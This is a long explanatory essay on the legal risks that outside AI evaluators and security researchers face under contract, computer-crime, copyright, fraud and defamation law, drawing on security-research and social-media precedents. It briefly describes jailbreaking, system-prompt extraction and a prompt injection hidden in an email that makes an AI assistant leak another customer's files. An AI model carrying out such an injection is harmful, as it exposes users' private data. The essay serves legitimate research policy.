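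The earlier example of the researcher without a lawyer shows how much this matters. His test had a benefit of 20 and a cost of 8, and a lawsuit would cost him 80. Suppose he reads Henderson and Lemley and lowers his estimate of the chance of a lawsuit from 20% to 1%. His expected cost falls from 24 to 8.8, so he should run the test. Now add a 40% chance of losing an account that is worth 30 to him because his other projects need it. His expected cost becomes

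8 + 0.01 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 20.8.

That is more than 20, so he declines again. Nearly all of the expected penalty now comes from the ban.

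## Computer-crime, copyright, fraud and defamation law

Henderson and Lemley's doubts about enforcement concern contracts and copyright licenses. Testers are also subject to other laws whether or not they accepted any terms, mainly those on computer crime, bypassing digital locks on copyrighted work, fraud and defamation. Some of these laws carry prison sentences. In the United States, the risk to evaluators from the first two has fallen since 2020. Fraud law has received much less attention, although it may apply to any audit that uses invented people.

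### Computer crime in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". It also lets some victims sue. Prompting a chatbot means using the developer's computers, so evaluators have long worried that doing so in breach of the terms of service could be a crime.

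In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to audit hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to rule that the CFAA could not constitutionally punish them. In 2018 the court found that they had a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting their identities" (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*). In 2020 it dismissed the case, concluding that the CFAA did not cover their plan. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

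The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. According to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, more than 75 prominent security researchers had urged the Court not to read the CFAA in a way that would criminalize valuable research. The Court ruled for Van Buren, holding that a person entitled to information on a computer does not violate the CFAA by getting it for a forbidden purpose. An evaluator with a working account is therefore probably safe from the CFAA if she only asks a chatbot for outputs that its terms forbid.

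Other tests are riskier. The Court left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can put part of a system off limits, and Xiao and colleagues consider the CFAA's application to attacks on AI a significant open question. If a tester hides instructions in an email so that a company's AI assistant will send her another customer's files, the test looks much more like ordinary hacking, because she never had a right to those files. She could reduce the risk by using two accounts of her own, one to send the attack and one as its target.

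Returning after a ban may also be risky. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook explicitly told it to stop. A banned evaluator who opens a new account could face the same argument, although that decision came before *Van Buren*.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state prosecutor from using state law, and the department can withdraw it. The *Sandvig* court had allowed the researchers' challenge to proceed partly because an earlier version of the policy was not binding. The policy also covers only security research, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warns that tests for discrimination, toxicity or inaccuracy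 may not qualify.

A company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show a loss. Some courts now count only technological harm, such as damaged data, and exclude the cost of lawyers and investigations. In those courts, a claim over an ordinary chatbot audit would probably fail because the audit damages nothing. Other courts define loss more broadly.

### Computer crime in Britain

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years, or longer if the person also impairs a computer. The Act has no defense for good-faith research.

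British evaluators also lack a ruling as helpful as *Van Buren*. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an American Express employee who was allowed to use the company's system and view certain customer accounts had gained unauthorized access when she opened others. That reasoning probably does not apply to someone who only asks a chatbot a forbidden question, but it could apply to someone who persuades the chatbot to reveal data meant for others.

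The government has been reviewing the Act since 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was looking at a legal defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. Researchers cannot rely on such a defense in court until Parliament enacts it. A defense written for security vulnerabilities might also not cover an evaluator who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

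### Copyright and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be copyrighted, so the rule might apply to evaluators who get around a chatbot's safeguards. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides whether to grant them.

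In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and security groups supported him and asked that the exemption also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents included the licensors of copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, who feared that an exemption for AI systems would extend to disc players that contain AI.

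The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the requested exemption, while accepting that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over services that run on their own servers, which an exemption would not change, and that Section 1201 probably did not apply to the researchers' methods.

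The Office considered three methods:

- **Opening new accounts after a ban.** A login system is a clear example of an access control, and hacking into one could violate Section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account enters valid credentials, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
- **Getting around rate limits.** These limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given period. They do not require any information or process to gain access, so they probably do not count as access controls. A researcher who waits between requests is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it.
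- **Jailbreaking.** Almost any ordinary prompt passes a chatbot's filters, so the filters do not control access to the software. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises the Office, agreed with it about accounts and rate limits. But unlike the Office, the NTIA thought that a researcher circumvents a control if she uses a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it.

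The NTIA also observed that liability under Section 1201 can cost more than a breach of contract. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The McGill audit recorded 145 successful attacks. If a US court disagreed with the Office and treated each successful attack in a study of that size as a separate act, the damages could range from $29,000 to $362,500.

The Office also found no specific example of anyone abandoning research because of Section 1201. That is weak evidence that nobody was deterred, because abandoned projects leave little trace. The Office's comments on account bans are more convincing. Baidu's suspensions had limited one team's tests of the Ernie chatbot, but Baidu did not need Section 1201 to suspend anyone.

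The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had supported the request, saw good news in the refusal because a researcher threatened under Section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning. But the Office's view does not bind judges, and the Office often described the evidence before it as thin.

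Breaking encryption is still legally risky. A researcher who decrypts a model stored inside a phone app to test it for bias may be circumventing an access control. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but the Office declined the NTIA's suggestion to interpret it as also covering some other AI research. The exemptions protect only the person who circumvents the control. Distributing tools for doing so remains illegal, which makes studies harder for others to repeat. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, Stoltz (2026) raises a related concern about researchers and journalists who need to analyze large amounts of material from the open web.

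In the current round, petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Any new exemption for AI research would have to come from those ten classes or wait for the next round, three years later. The Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely, so the protection for security research should continue.

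### Fraud and invented users

Xiao and colleagues planned a study to test whether simple disguises and various ID cards would fool online age checks. They designed it to avoid unauthorized access, but a legal clinic told them that their main problem was fraud law, because they would be presenting false information.

Wire fraud is the broadest federal offense and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded.

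An auditor might open 20 ChatGPT accounts, half as 14-year-olds and half as adults, then ask the same questions about extreme dieting from each one and compare the answers. The birth dates are false, and probably material, since ChatGPT has special protections for teenagers. An invented first name probably matters less. She may be open to a fraud charge even though only software reads the birth dates. Prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud partly for disguising his computer while he downloaded academic articles. He died before trial, so no court decided whether misleading a computer in this way was fraud.

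The auditor's intent is a better defense. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over undercover reporting at an eye clinic, partly because the journalists' only scheme was "to expose publicly any bad practices", which is similar to the auditor's aim. But *Desnick* was a civil case, and courts have not treated undercover journalists consistently.

The interstate requirement offers little protection, since some courts treat any use of the internet as meeting it. Whether she is trying to obtain money or property is harder to settle. If she uses the free trials on all 20 accounts to avoid paying for a subscription, she arguably deprives OpenAI of money. If she tries to extract its system prompt, she may be trying to obtain property, because the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property. Comparing answers that any teenager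 could receive is much safer.

Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to pay the normal price for any service they test. That is still sensible, but it protects them less than it seemed to when the paper appeared. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money or property through a material lie can be guilty of fraud without intending to cause any economic loss. Prosecutors would have to show that the auditor sought to obtain property, and a chatbot's advice on dieting does not clearly count as property. A conviction seems unlikely, though how these rules apply to a chatbot audit is far from settled.

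The consequences also depend on who is accused. Xiao and colleagues contrast a tenured professor with a graduate student who could lose a visa after a fraud conviction. They also worry about political prosecutions. For example, a state that requires age checks might charge researchers who show that the checks don't work.

Fake identity documents are legally riskier than fake profiles because separate laws restrict making and using them. Courts disagree about whether a forgery must be convincing to be illegal. One research team reduced the risk by altering only photocopies, and only details that the law allowed people to black out, such as signatures and expiration dates. Xiao and colleagues also suggest borrowing from film prop makers, whose fake documents look real only on camera. For example, a one-sided card might fool an age-checking system but be of little use as ID in a bar.

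The company's consent would remove most of the fraud risk, though it could also defeat the purpose of the audit.

### Defamation and published results

Defamation law concerns false statements that reach a third person and damage someone's reputation. An evaluator therefore cannot defame a developer by testing its product and keeping the results private. The risk begins when she shares the results, so she has a reason to withhold them or remove the product's name.

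Accurate results are usually protected from defamation claims in the United States. On matters of public concern, a company that sues generally has to prove that the statement is false. A leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute over safety, and would also have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Many states have laws that let courts dismiss weak suits over public advocacy early and make the company pay the evaluator's legal fees.

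English law is harder on evaluators because they have to prove that what they wrote was true. But the Defamation Act 2013 requires a company to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. It also protects peer-reviewed articles in scientific and academic journals, unless the writer acted with malice. A report on an evaluator's own website does not get that protection, though it may qualify for a defense for publication in the public interest.

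In both countries, an evaluator's wording affects what evidence she needs. An evaluator who writes that a chatbot gave harmful answers in 62% of runs can support the claim with her transcripts, even if the developer has since changed the model. If she writes that the company knew about the danger and hid it, she also needs evidence about the company.

The table gives rough risk levels for a good-faith evaluator without special permission. It covers these four bodies of law, not breach of contract or the laws on sexual images.

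| Method | Main law | Level of risk | Who can sue or prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for forbidden outputs or jailbreaking a chatbot from a valid account | CFAA, Section 1201 | Low in the US, higher when extracting a system prompt | Federal prosecutors, the developer |
| The same test in Britain | Computer Misuse Act | Probably low, but less settled | UK prosecutors |
| Opening a new account after a ban | CFAA | Moderate and unsettled | Federal prosecutors, the developer |
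| Making an AI assistant reveal other people's data | CFAA, Computer Misuse Act | High | US and UK prosecutors; in the US, also the affected company |
| Decrypting a model to test it for bias | Section 1201 | Moderate | The copyright owner; federal prosecutors if done for financial gain |
| Auditing with invented users at the normal price | Wire fraud, state fraud law | Low but unsettled | Federal and state prosecutors, the developer |
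| Using fake identity documents | Identity fraud laws | High | Federal and state prosecutors |
| Publishing accurate, documented results | Defamation | Low in the US, higher in England | The company or person criticized |
| Publishing accusations without evidence | Defamation | High | The company or person criticized |

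## What security researchers gave up under legal threat

Software security researchers have worked under most of these laws for decades, and several teams have tried to measure how much research did not happen because of legal fears.

The best-known case began in 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group developing copy protection for music, invited the public to try to break it. A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten took part and wrote a conference paper on its methods. In the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Matthew Oppenheim, who was SDMI's secretary and a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), told Felten that publication would break the challenge's click-through agreement and could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). He accepted that the team's motives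 were scientific. He also sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, the conference's program chair and the commander of the naval laboratory where the chair worked.

The team withdrew the paper. In a statement read at the conference, Felten (2001) called litigation "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain", regardless of the merits of the other side's case. The threats also covered the conference organizers and both groups' employers, so the researchers' decision affected people who had less to gain from the paper.

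Felten's team later asked a court to declare that they had a right to publish. The recording industry promised not to sue over a presentation that August, and the judge dismissed the case in November. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security researchers drop DMCA censorship case*, the team decided not to appeal, although Felten would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling". The threat delayed the paper by only about four months, but later researchers had no judgment to rely on.

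### From full disclosure to bug bounties

Researchers had already argued for years over what to do with the flaws they found. From 1993, many posted the details to a public mailing list called Bugtraq, a practice called full disclosure. Critics said this helped criminals. A defense published by USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, argued that the internet had not collapsed after six years of the practice. Supporters also thought they had little choice, because software companies had what USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000) called "a notoriously bad track record" in handling flaws.

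The companies complained that researchers never gave them a chance to respond. In 2000 a researcher using the name Rain Forest Puppy proposed a compromise. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, his policy gave a company five working days to reply to a report, but the company did not necessarily have to fix the flaw in that time. He encouraged researchers to publish if the company did not reply.

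This was an early form of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the product's maker and publishes it after an agreed time. Some companies went further and offered bug bounties, or payments for reported flaws. A few of these programs appeared from 1995 onward, and the number began to grow in about 2013.

Public pressure may have pushed companies to change. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. But when The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long the flaws in their data stayed unfixed, the curves did not seem to support the idea that disclosure speeds up fixes. The plot is weaker evidence than the original analysis because it does not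 adjust for differences between flaws, such as how serious they are, but the effect may still be less certain than the precise figures suggest.

Companies themselves gave other reasons. In 2015 the NTIA, the agency that advises the Copyright Office, convened a group of companies, researchers and civil liberties organizations that surveyed 285 technology companies. In NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, four in five of the companies with well-developed procedures said they had a disclosure policy because their customers cared about security. Two-thirds cited social responsibility, and 54% said such procedures lowered other costs. The questionnaire did not offer fear of public embarrassment as an answer, so the survey can't show how much that mattered.

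In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers in the 1990s used full disclosure to establish themselves as trustworthy, employable experts. Companies eventually hired many people of the kind they had once seen as a threat.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher who gets a company's consent in advance is in a much stronger legal position. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how easily researchers could get that consent. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 companies that make consumer technology, such as printers, drones and smart home devices, and asked each for permission to test one product. About half of the emails mentioned the DMCA. If a company did not reply, three of the four researchers also sent a letter to its lawyers.

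Of the 75 companies, 36 replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten began a conversation but never reached a decision. The team ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the experiment allowed only written contact. The main analysis covered 53 companies, leaving out those six and 16 that had not replied and might never have seen the request.

Companies gave permission to academics in 13 of 33 cases (39%) and to independent researchers in 2 of 20 (10%). These figures exclude 22 cases, all but one of which were either independents' requests that companies may not have seen or academics' exchanges that the team had ended. If all 75 companies are counted, the rates fall to 34% for academics and 5% for independents, and the academics' rate goes from about four times the independents' to about six times.

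The difference is large, but it comes from only four people. Both academics were well known, with more than 150 papers between them, and a junior researcher at a less famous university might have done worse. One of the independents sent no letters, but the other's letters got no replies, so letters from both would probably not have changed the result much.

Only two of the 15 companies gave permission without conditions, and four-fifths asked for advance warning of the findings. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a nondisclosure agreement. A researcher who accepted such terms would be safer from a lawsuit, but the company could keep her findings from the public.

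Companies seemed less likely to give permission when a request mentioned the DMCA. They granted 7 of the 29 requests that mentioned it and 8 of the 24 that didn't, but a difference that small could easily be chance. One company that refused explained, "we don't give permissions outside company-sponsored hacks."

Asking a company for permission can itself be risky. The two researchers who withdrew from the experiment for fear of retribution had some projects funded by such companies. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues add that a refusal could have made it harder for them to study the product later. A refusal also means a researcher can no longer argue that nobody told her to stop.

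### How many researchers dropped a target

The same team surveyed security researchers about their own decisions. Asking people whether legal fears have stopped them encourages them to say yes, and people with a general grievance against technology companies may agree with almost any complaint.

The team therefore hid the legal question among four distractors. Respondents saw five reasons in random order and moved a slider for each to show how far they agreed that they had chosen not to study a target because of it. The reasons were legal concerns, an unpopular product, a lack of data, a lack of computing power, and the time required. If respondents were just inclined to complain, they should have agreed with all five about equally.

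Respondents were about 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the average distractor, and 14% agreed strongly with the legal reason alone. But more respondents also disagreed strongly with it than with the average distractor, so legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

Of the 110 respondents, 38% agreed to some degree that legal concerns had led them to drop a target. A differently worded question gave a lower figure. The team also asked whether respondents had ever feared legal action and, if so, whether the fear had stopped or changed a project. About half had, and about half of those said it had affected a project, or roughly a quarter of all respondents. Some researchers who said they had never feared legal action still said that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Perhaps they avoided risky products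 so routinely that they never had a reason to be afraid.

Actual threats were less common. Twenty-two percent had received one, and two people had been defendants in court. Half of those threatened strongly agreed that they had avoided a target over legal concerns, while 29% strongly disagreed. One researcher destroyed their notes and "did something else", but others published anonymously or ignored the threat.

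These percentages describe only the people who answered. The team invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists, and 158 (11.5%) visited the survey page. The team then removed people who did not study vulnerabilities or did not finish, which left 110, or 8% of those invited. Distractors can't correct for who chose to respond, because they only affect how people answer.

Suppose that everyone invited was a security researcher, and that only 10% of those missing from the results had dropped a target. The true rate would then be

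0.08 × 38% + 0.92 × 10% ≈ 12%.

If half of the missing people had dropped a target, the share who had done so would be about 49%. The survey shows that legal concerns stopped a substantial number of researchers, but not what share of the profession they represent. The invitation mentioned "challenges" rather than the law, which may have limited the bias. But the team drew its list from people recently active on the mailing lists, so the list probably omitted anyone whom legal threats had already driven out of the field.

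### Flaws that researchers kept to themselves

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risks, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. The article by Pisaniello and colleagues on researchers' experiences with lawyers is based on the same study.

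The researchers Park and Thomas interviewed cited contract law far more often than any other source of risk, including the American and British hacking laws, the DMCA, defamation and fraud. They said that essential work often meant possibly breaching a product's terms of service. Park and Thomas chose them because they had experienced legal risk, so the interviews cannot show how common such experiences are.

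Some researchers abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. One told the interviewers, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that," according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research. Others found flaws and told nobody. This leaves users exposed and can endanger the researcher, because a collection of unreported flaws is valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Three researchers described being offered "life-changing money" for the flaws they had found and their silence. One reported being tempted but not selling.

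Interviewees who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry, which complicates the idea that academics are the "legal haves".

The NTIA group's survey of 414 researchers is more encouraging. Ninety-two percent said they usually reported flaws through some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4% usually told nobody. Yet 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate before reporting. Many researchers evidently hesitate and then report anyway, and NTIA concluded that fear of legal action was not "a barrier per se". The survey covered flaws people had already found, so it provides little evidence about tests they never ran. Its organizers also recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected to reach mostly people who already knew about disclosure.

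Doe and Whittaker's 2026 survey covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. About half had received a legal threat, more than twice the 2017 figure. That does not prove that threats have become more common, because the 2026 survey also counted threats against a respondent's employer. Its advertisements also said it was about threats, which the organizers expected to attract people with bad experiences.

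Of the respondents who received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said fear of threats had affected what they did. Doe and Whittaker quote one researcher's reason for delaying publication: "My company didn't want to deal with legal intimidation".

These two results are compatible if threats are better at stopping researchers from starting work than at making them withdraw it. A researcher who receives a lawyer's letter about a finished report has already spent the time and money, and would lose most of the benefit by withdrawing it. Someone choosing between two new projects loses much less by picking the safer one. If threats do work this way, studies of how researchers respond to them will miss much of the effect, because the most cautious researchers avoid work that would provoke one.

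### Hosted models and purchased devices

A researcher who buys a printer can take it apart at home, but testing a website means using someone else's server, and so does testing ChatGPT or Claude. Peters (2007), in *CSI Working Group on Web Security Research Law*, explains that a careless test of a website can harm the company and its customers, while an owner who breaks a device during a test harms only themselves. Almost all members of the group, which included researchers, lawyers and US Justice Department officials, therefore thought the law should treat the two kinds of testing differently, although many also thought the law was too strict on people who test websites.

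Some security researchers were treated badly. Daniel Cuthbert, a British security contractor, donated £30 online to a tsunami appeal at the end of 2004. When no confirmation appeared, he suspected the site was fraudulent and quickly tested its security. A court convicted him under the Computer Misuse Act and ordered him to pay £1,000 in fines and costs. He left the industry and became a photographer in Thailand.

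Eric McCarty's case is less clear-cut. He found he could read the personal data of applicants to the University of Southern California, and proved it by sending seven people's records to a journalist, who told the university. McCarty pleaded guilty to a computer crime and received six months of house arrest. He said he could not afford a trial, but The Register (2007) reported that comments on his computer suggested he wanted revenge.

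Pascal Meunier, who taught computer security at Purdue University, told CSO magazine in 2007 that the threat of harassment alone had restricted his research, according to a copy of the article on the Information Security News mailing list. He had planned to tell students who found a flaw in a website to delete the evidence and not tell him about it. In a post for CERIAS, Purdue's security research center, he wrote that he had exhausted his "limited pool of bravery". He softened his advice after corresponding with CERT/CC, an organization that passes reports of flaws to companies and can shield the people who found them.

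Several researchers in Peters's group said they would hesitate to report even a flaw they had found by accident. They grew more reluctant as they learned more from the Justice Department officials. Explaining the rules to AI evaluators may therefore not make them bolder if the rules are harsh.

AI evaluators who stick to ordinary prompts face less risk of prosecution than Cuthbert and McCarty did. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a system in breach of its terms of service might be enough to violate the US hacking law, but the Supreme Court removed much of that risk in 2021. Ordinary chatbot audits also do not expose anyone's private records.

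AI evaluators can lose access more easily than security researchers who own the devices they test. A printer company can threaten a researcher, but it can't easily take her printer back, so she can repeat her tests during a legal dispute. An AI developer can immediately cut off a tester's access to a hosted model without taking legal action.

In 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unfixed flaws in Windows, along with code that exploited them. Microsoft said the researcher had not coordinated the disclosure properly. Windows Central quoted a company statement that its Digital Crimes Unit would pursue attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". After many security researchers objected, Microsoft said it had no intention of taking action against people for conducting or publishing research. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*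 (Simpson, 2026) reports the researcher's allegation that Microsoft had deleted the account used to report flaws to the company. If so, the researcher lost the official reporting channel but could still study Windows on a computer at home. If the product had been a hosted chatbot, closing the researcher's user account would have ended the research as well.

The timing of penalties also differs between security research and AI evaluation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group, concluded from interviews that nearly every documented case of poor treatment involved disclosure, Gizmodo reported. Disclosure.io's archive, *Research Threats*, listed 75 confirmed incidents by July 2026, and many began when someone reported or published a flaw. A printer manufacturer usually does not know about a test until the researcher gets in touch, whereas an AI developer receives every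 prompt and can close the account before the evaluator has a result. Legal threats and account bans may therefore stop more AI tests partway through than the security evidence suggests.

Some security researchers protected themselves by publishing anonymously or by giving their findings to a journalist. Anonymity is less useful to AI evaluators, because a developer may be able to match published transcripts to an account in its logs. Evaluators could leave out the transcripts, but readers would then find it harder to check the results.

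The percentages from security research cannot be used as estimates for AI, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI evaluators this way. Contracts probably matter for AI evaluators too, since hosted models come with terms of service. The difference between academics and independents may also carry over. Anthropic requires prior authorization for jailbreaking, and if it and other developers respond as the companies in the 2017 experiment did, a well-known professor will be much more likely to get permission than a hobbyist.

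Coordinated disclosure may be harder to apply to AI. It works best when a researcher reports a specific flaw, the company fixes it, and both then publish. If an evaluator finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients, there may be no single fix to wait for, so the two sides would have to agree on another publication date.

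## What happened to outside research on social media platforms

Social media researchers, like AI evaluators, often study services that run on a company's servers and under its terms. Three disputes show different ways research can be lost. Facebook cut off a team that refused to stop. AlgorithmWatch closed its project after a warning. X sued a nonprofit that kept publishing, while other researchers dropped their studies of X.

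### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. The volunteers used their own accounts, so the team avoided the legal risks of creating fake ones.

Clark (2021) gave Facebook's account in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. The company told the researchers in summer 2020 that the extension would break its terms. In October it sent a formal letter giving them 45 days to stop collecting data. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, apps, pages and platform access.

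Clark said the extension collected data about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. He also said Facebook was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

The argument about the order failed within days. In the letter *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Facebook's chief executive that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had already backed down. According to *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*, a spokesman told Wired that the order was not the reason for disabling the accounts, but that it required Facebook to have privacy rules, which the researchers had broken.

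The complaint about consent had some basis, but probably not much. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* describes two reviews of the extension, which found that it collected ads and targeting details but no personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla had encouraged people to install the extension, so it was not neutral, but anyone could check the public code. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argues that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. If so, Clark's statement was literally true but much less alarming than it sounded.

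Facebook had also offered the team its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 US elections, which Clark called more comprehensive than the team's, but the researchers declined. Data from Facebook would have been a poor way to check Facebook's own records. Verdict reported that Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said the team had used its access to find systemic flaws in the company's public ad archive.

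According to Gizmodo, the researchers gave a different account of the timing, claiming that Facebook imposed the ban only hours after learning that they would also study its role in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook had objected to the extension long before that, so the new study might explain the date of the ban but not the original objection.

The ban took away the access Edelson's team had used to examine the ad archive and the spread of misinformation. The volunteer project apparently continued, since Mozilla's download page shows an update to the extension in November 2022.

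### Instagram and AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, used a similar method to study Instagram, which Facebook owns. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that copied their feeds. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged users to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used the same data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

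In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said the project broke its ban on automated data collection and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem. Facebook also argued that the project violated the GDPR, Europe's main privacy law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part.

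AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted those people's data on arrival. So the extension did send the data, and Facebook's complaint had a factual basis, but immediate deletion left little to misuse. No court decided whether the deletion was enough to comply with the law. On July 13 the group ended the project and deleted its data, leaving only anonymized copies with its media partners.

Facebook denied to the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had threatened a lawsuit. Even if Facebook never mentioned a lawsuit, the group could reasonably have taken "more formal engagement" as a threat. The group said it could not risk going to court against a company valued at a trillion dollars.

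AlgorithmWatch chose to end its Instagram project while it still had a working extension and willing volunteers. It made the story public only after Facebook had cut off the NYU researchers. Without that second dispute, outsiders might never have learned why the project ended. AlgorithmWatch suspects that other cases have gone unreported.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published reports accusing X of allowing hate speech and misinformation to spread. X sued in July 2023. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, reports that X accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers,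 so privacy does not seem to have been X's main complaint.

A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that at the hearing, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. The appeals court has apparently not yet ruled.

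The lawsuit did not stop CCDH from investigating Musk's companies. In 2026, CCDH estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children. The lawsuit may have deterred other researchers more than it did CCDH.

In 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) surveyed academic and civil society researchers about their projects on X. Researchers had founded CITR in 2022 after the NYU dispute, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Reuters reported that respondents had canceled 30 projects and moved 27 to other platforms, while 47 had stalled and another 47 continued. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

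The survey found 104 disrupted projects, but its totals do not separate projects that researchers dropped out of fear from those they could no longer afford after X ended free access to its data that year. People who had lost a project probably had more reason to respond. The survey also cannot show what share of all research on X was lost, which would require counting studies before and after the changes.

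### Lost data and higher prices

X's new prices for large amounts of data started at about $42,000 a month, more than most research teams could pay. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academics and nonprofits but not to most commercial newsrooms.

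Facebook had already cut back CrowdTangle before the closure. In *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*, AlgorithmWatch complained that outsiders could not get figures such as reach, the number of people who see a post.

These changes stopped studies however much risk researchers were willing to take. A promise not to sue would not have reopened CrowdTangle or paid X's fees. But losing official access can also make researchers hold back. A researcher who can no longer get data through an official tool may consider scraping (collecting it automatically from the website). She then has to worry about the terms that Facebook cited against the NYU team and X cited in court.

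### Data access under the Digital Services Act

AlgorithmWatch responded to its dispute by asking European lawmakers to guarantee access to data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now guarantees access for some researchers. The article covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

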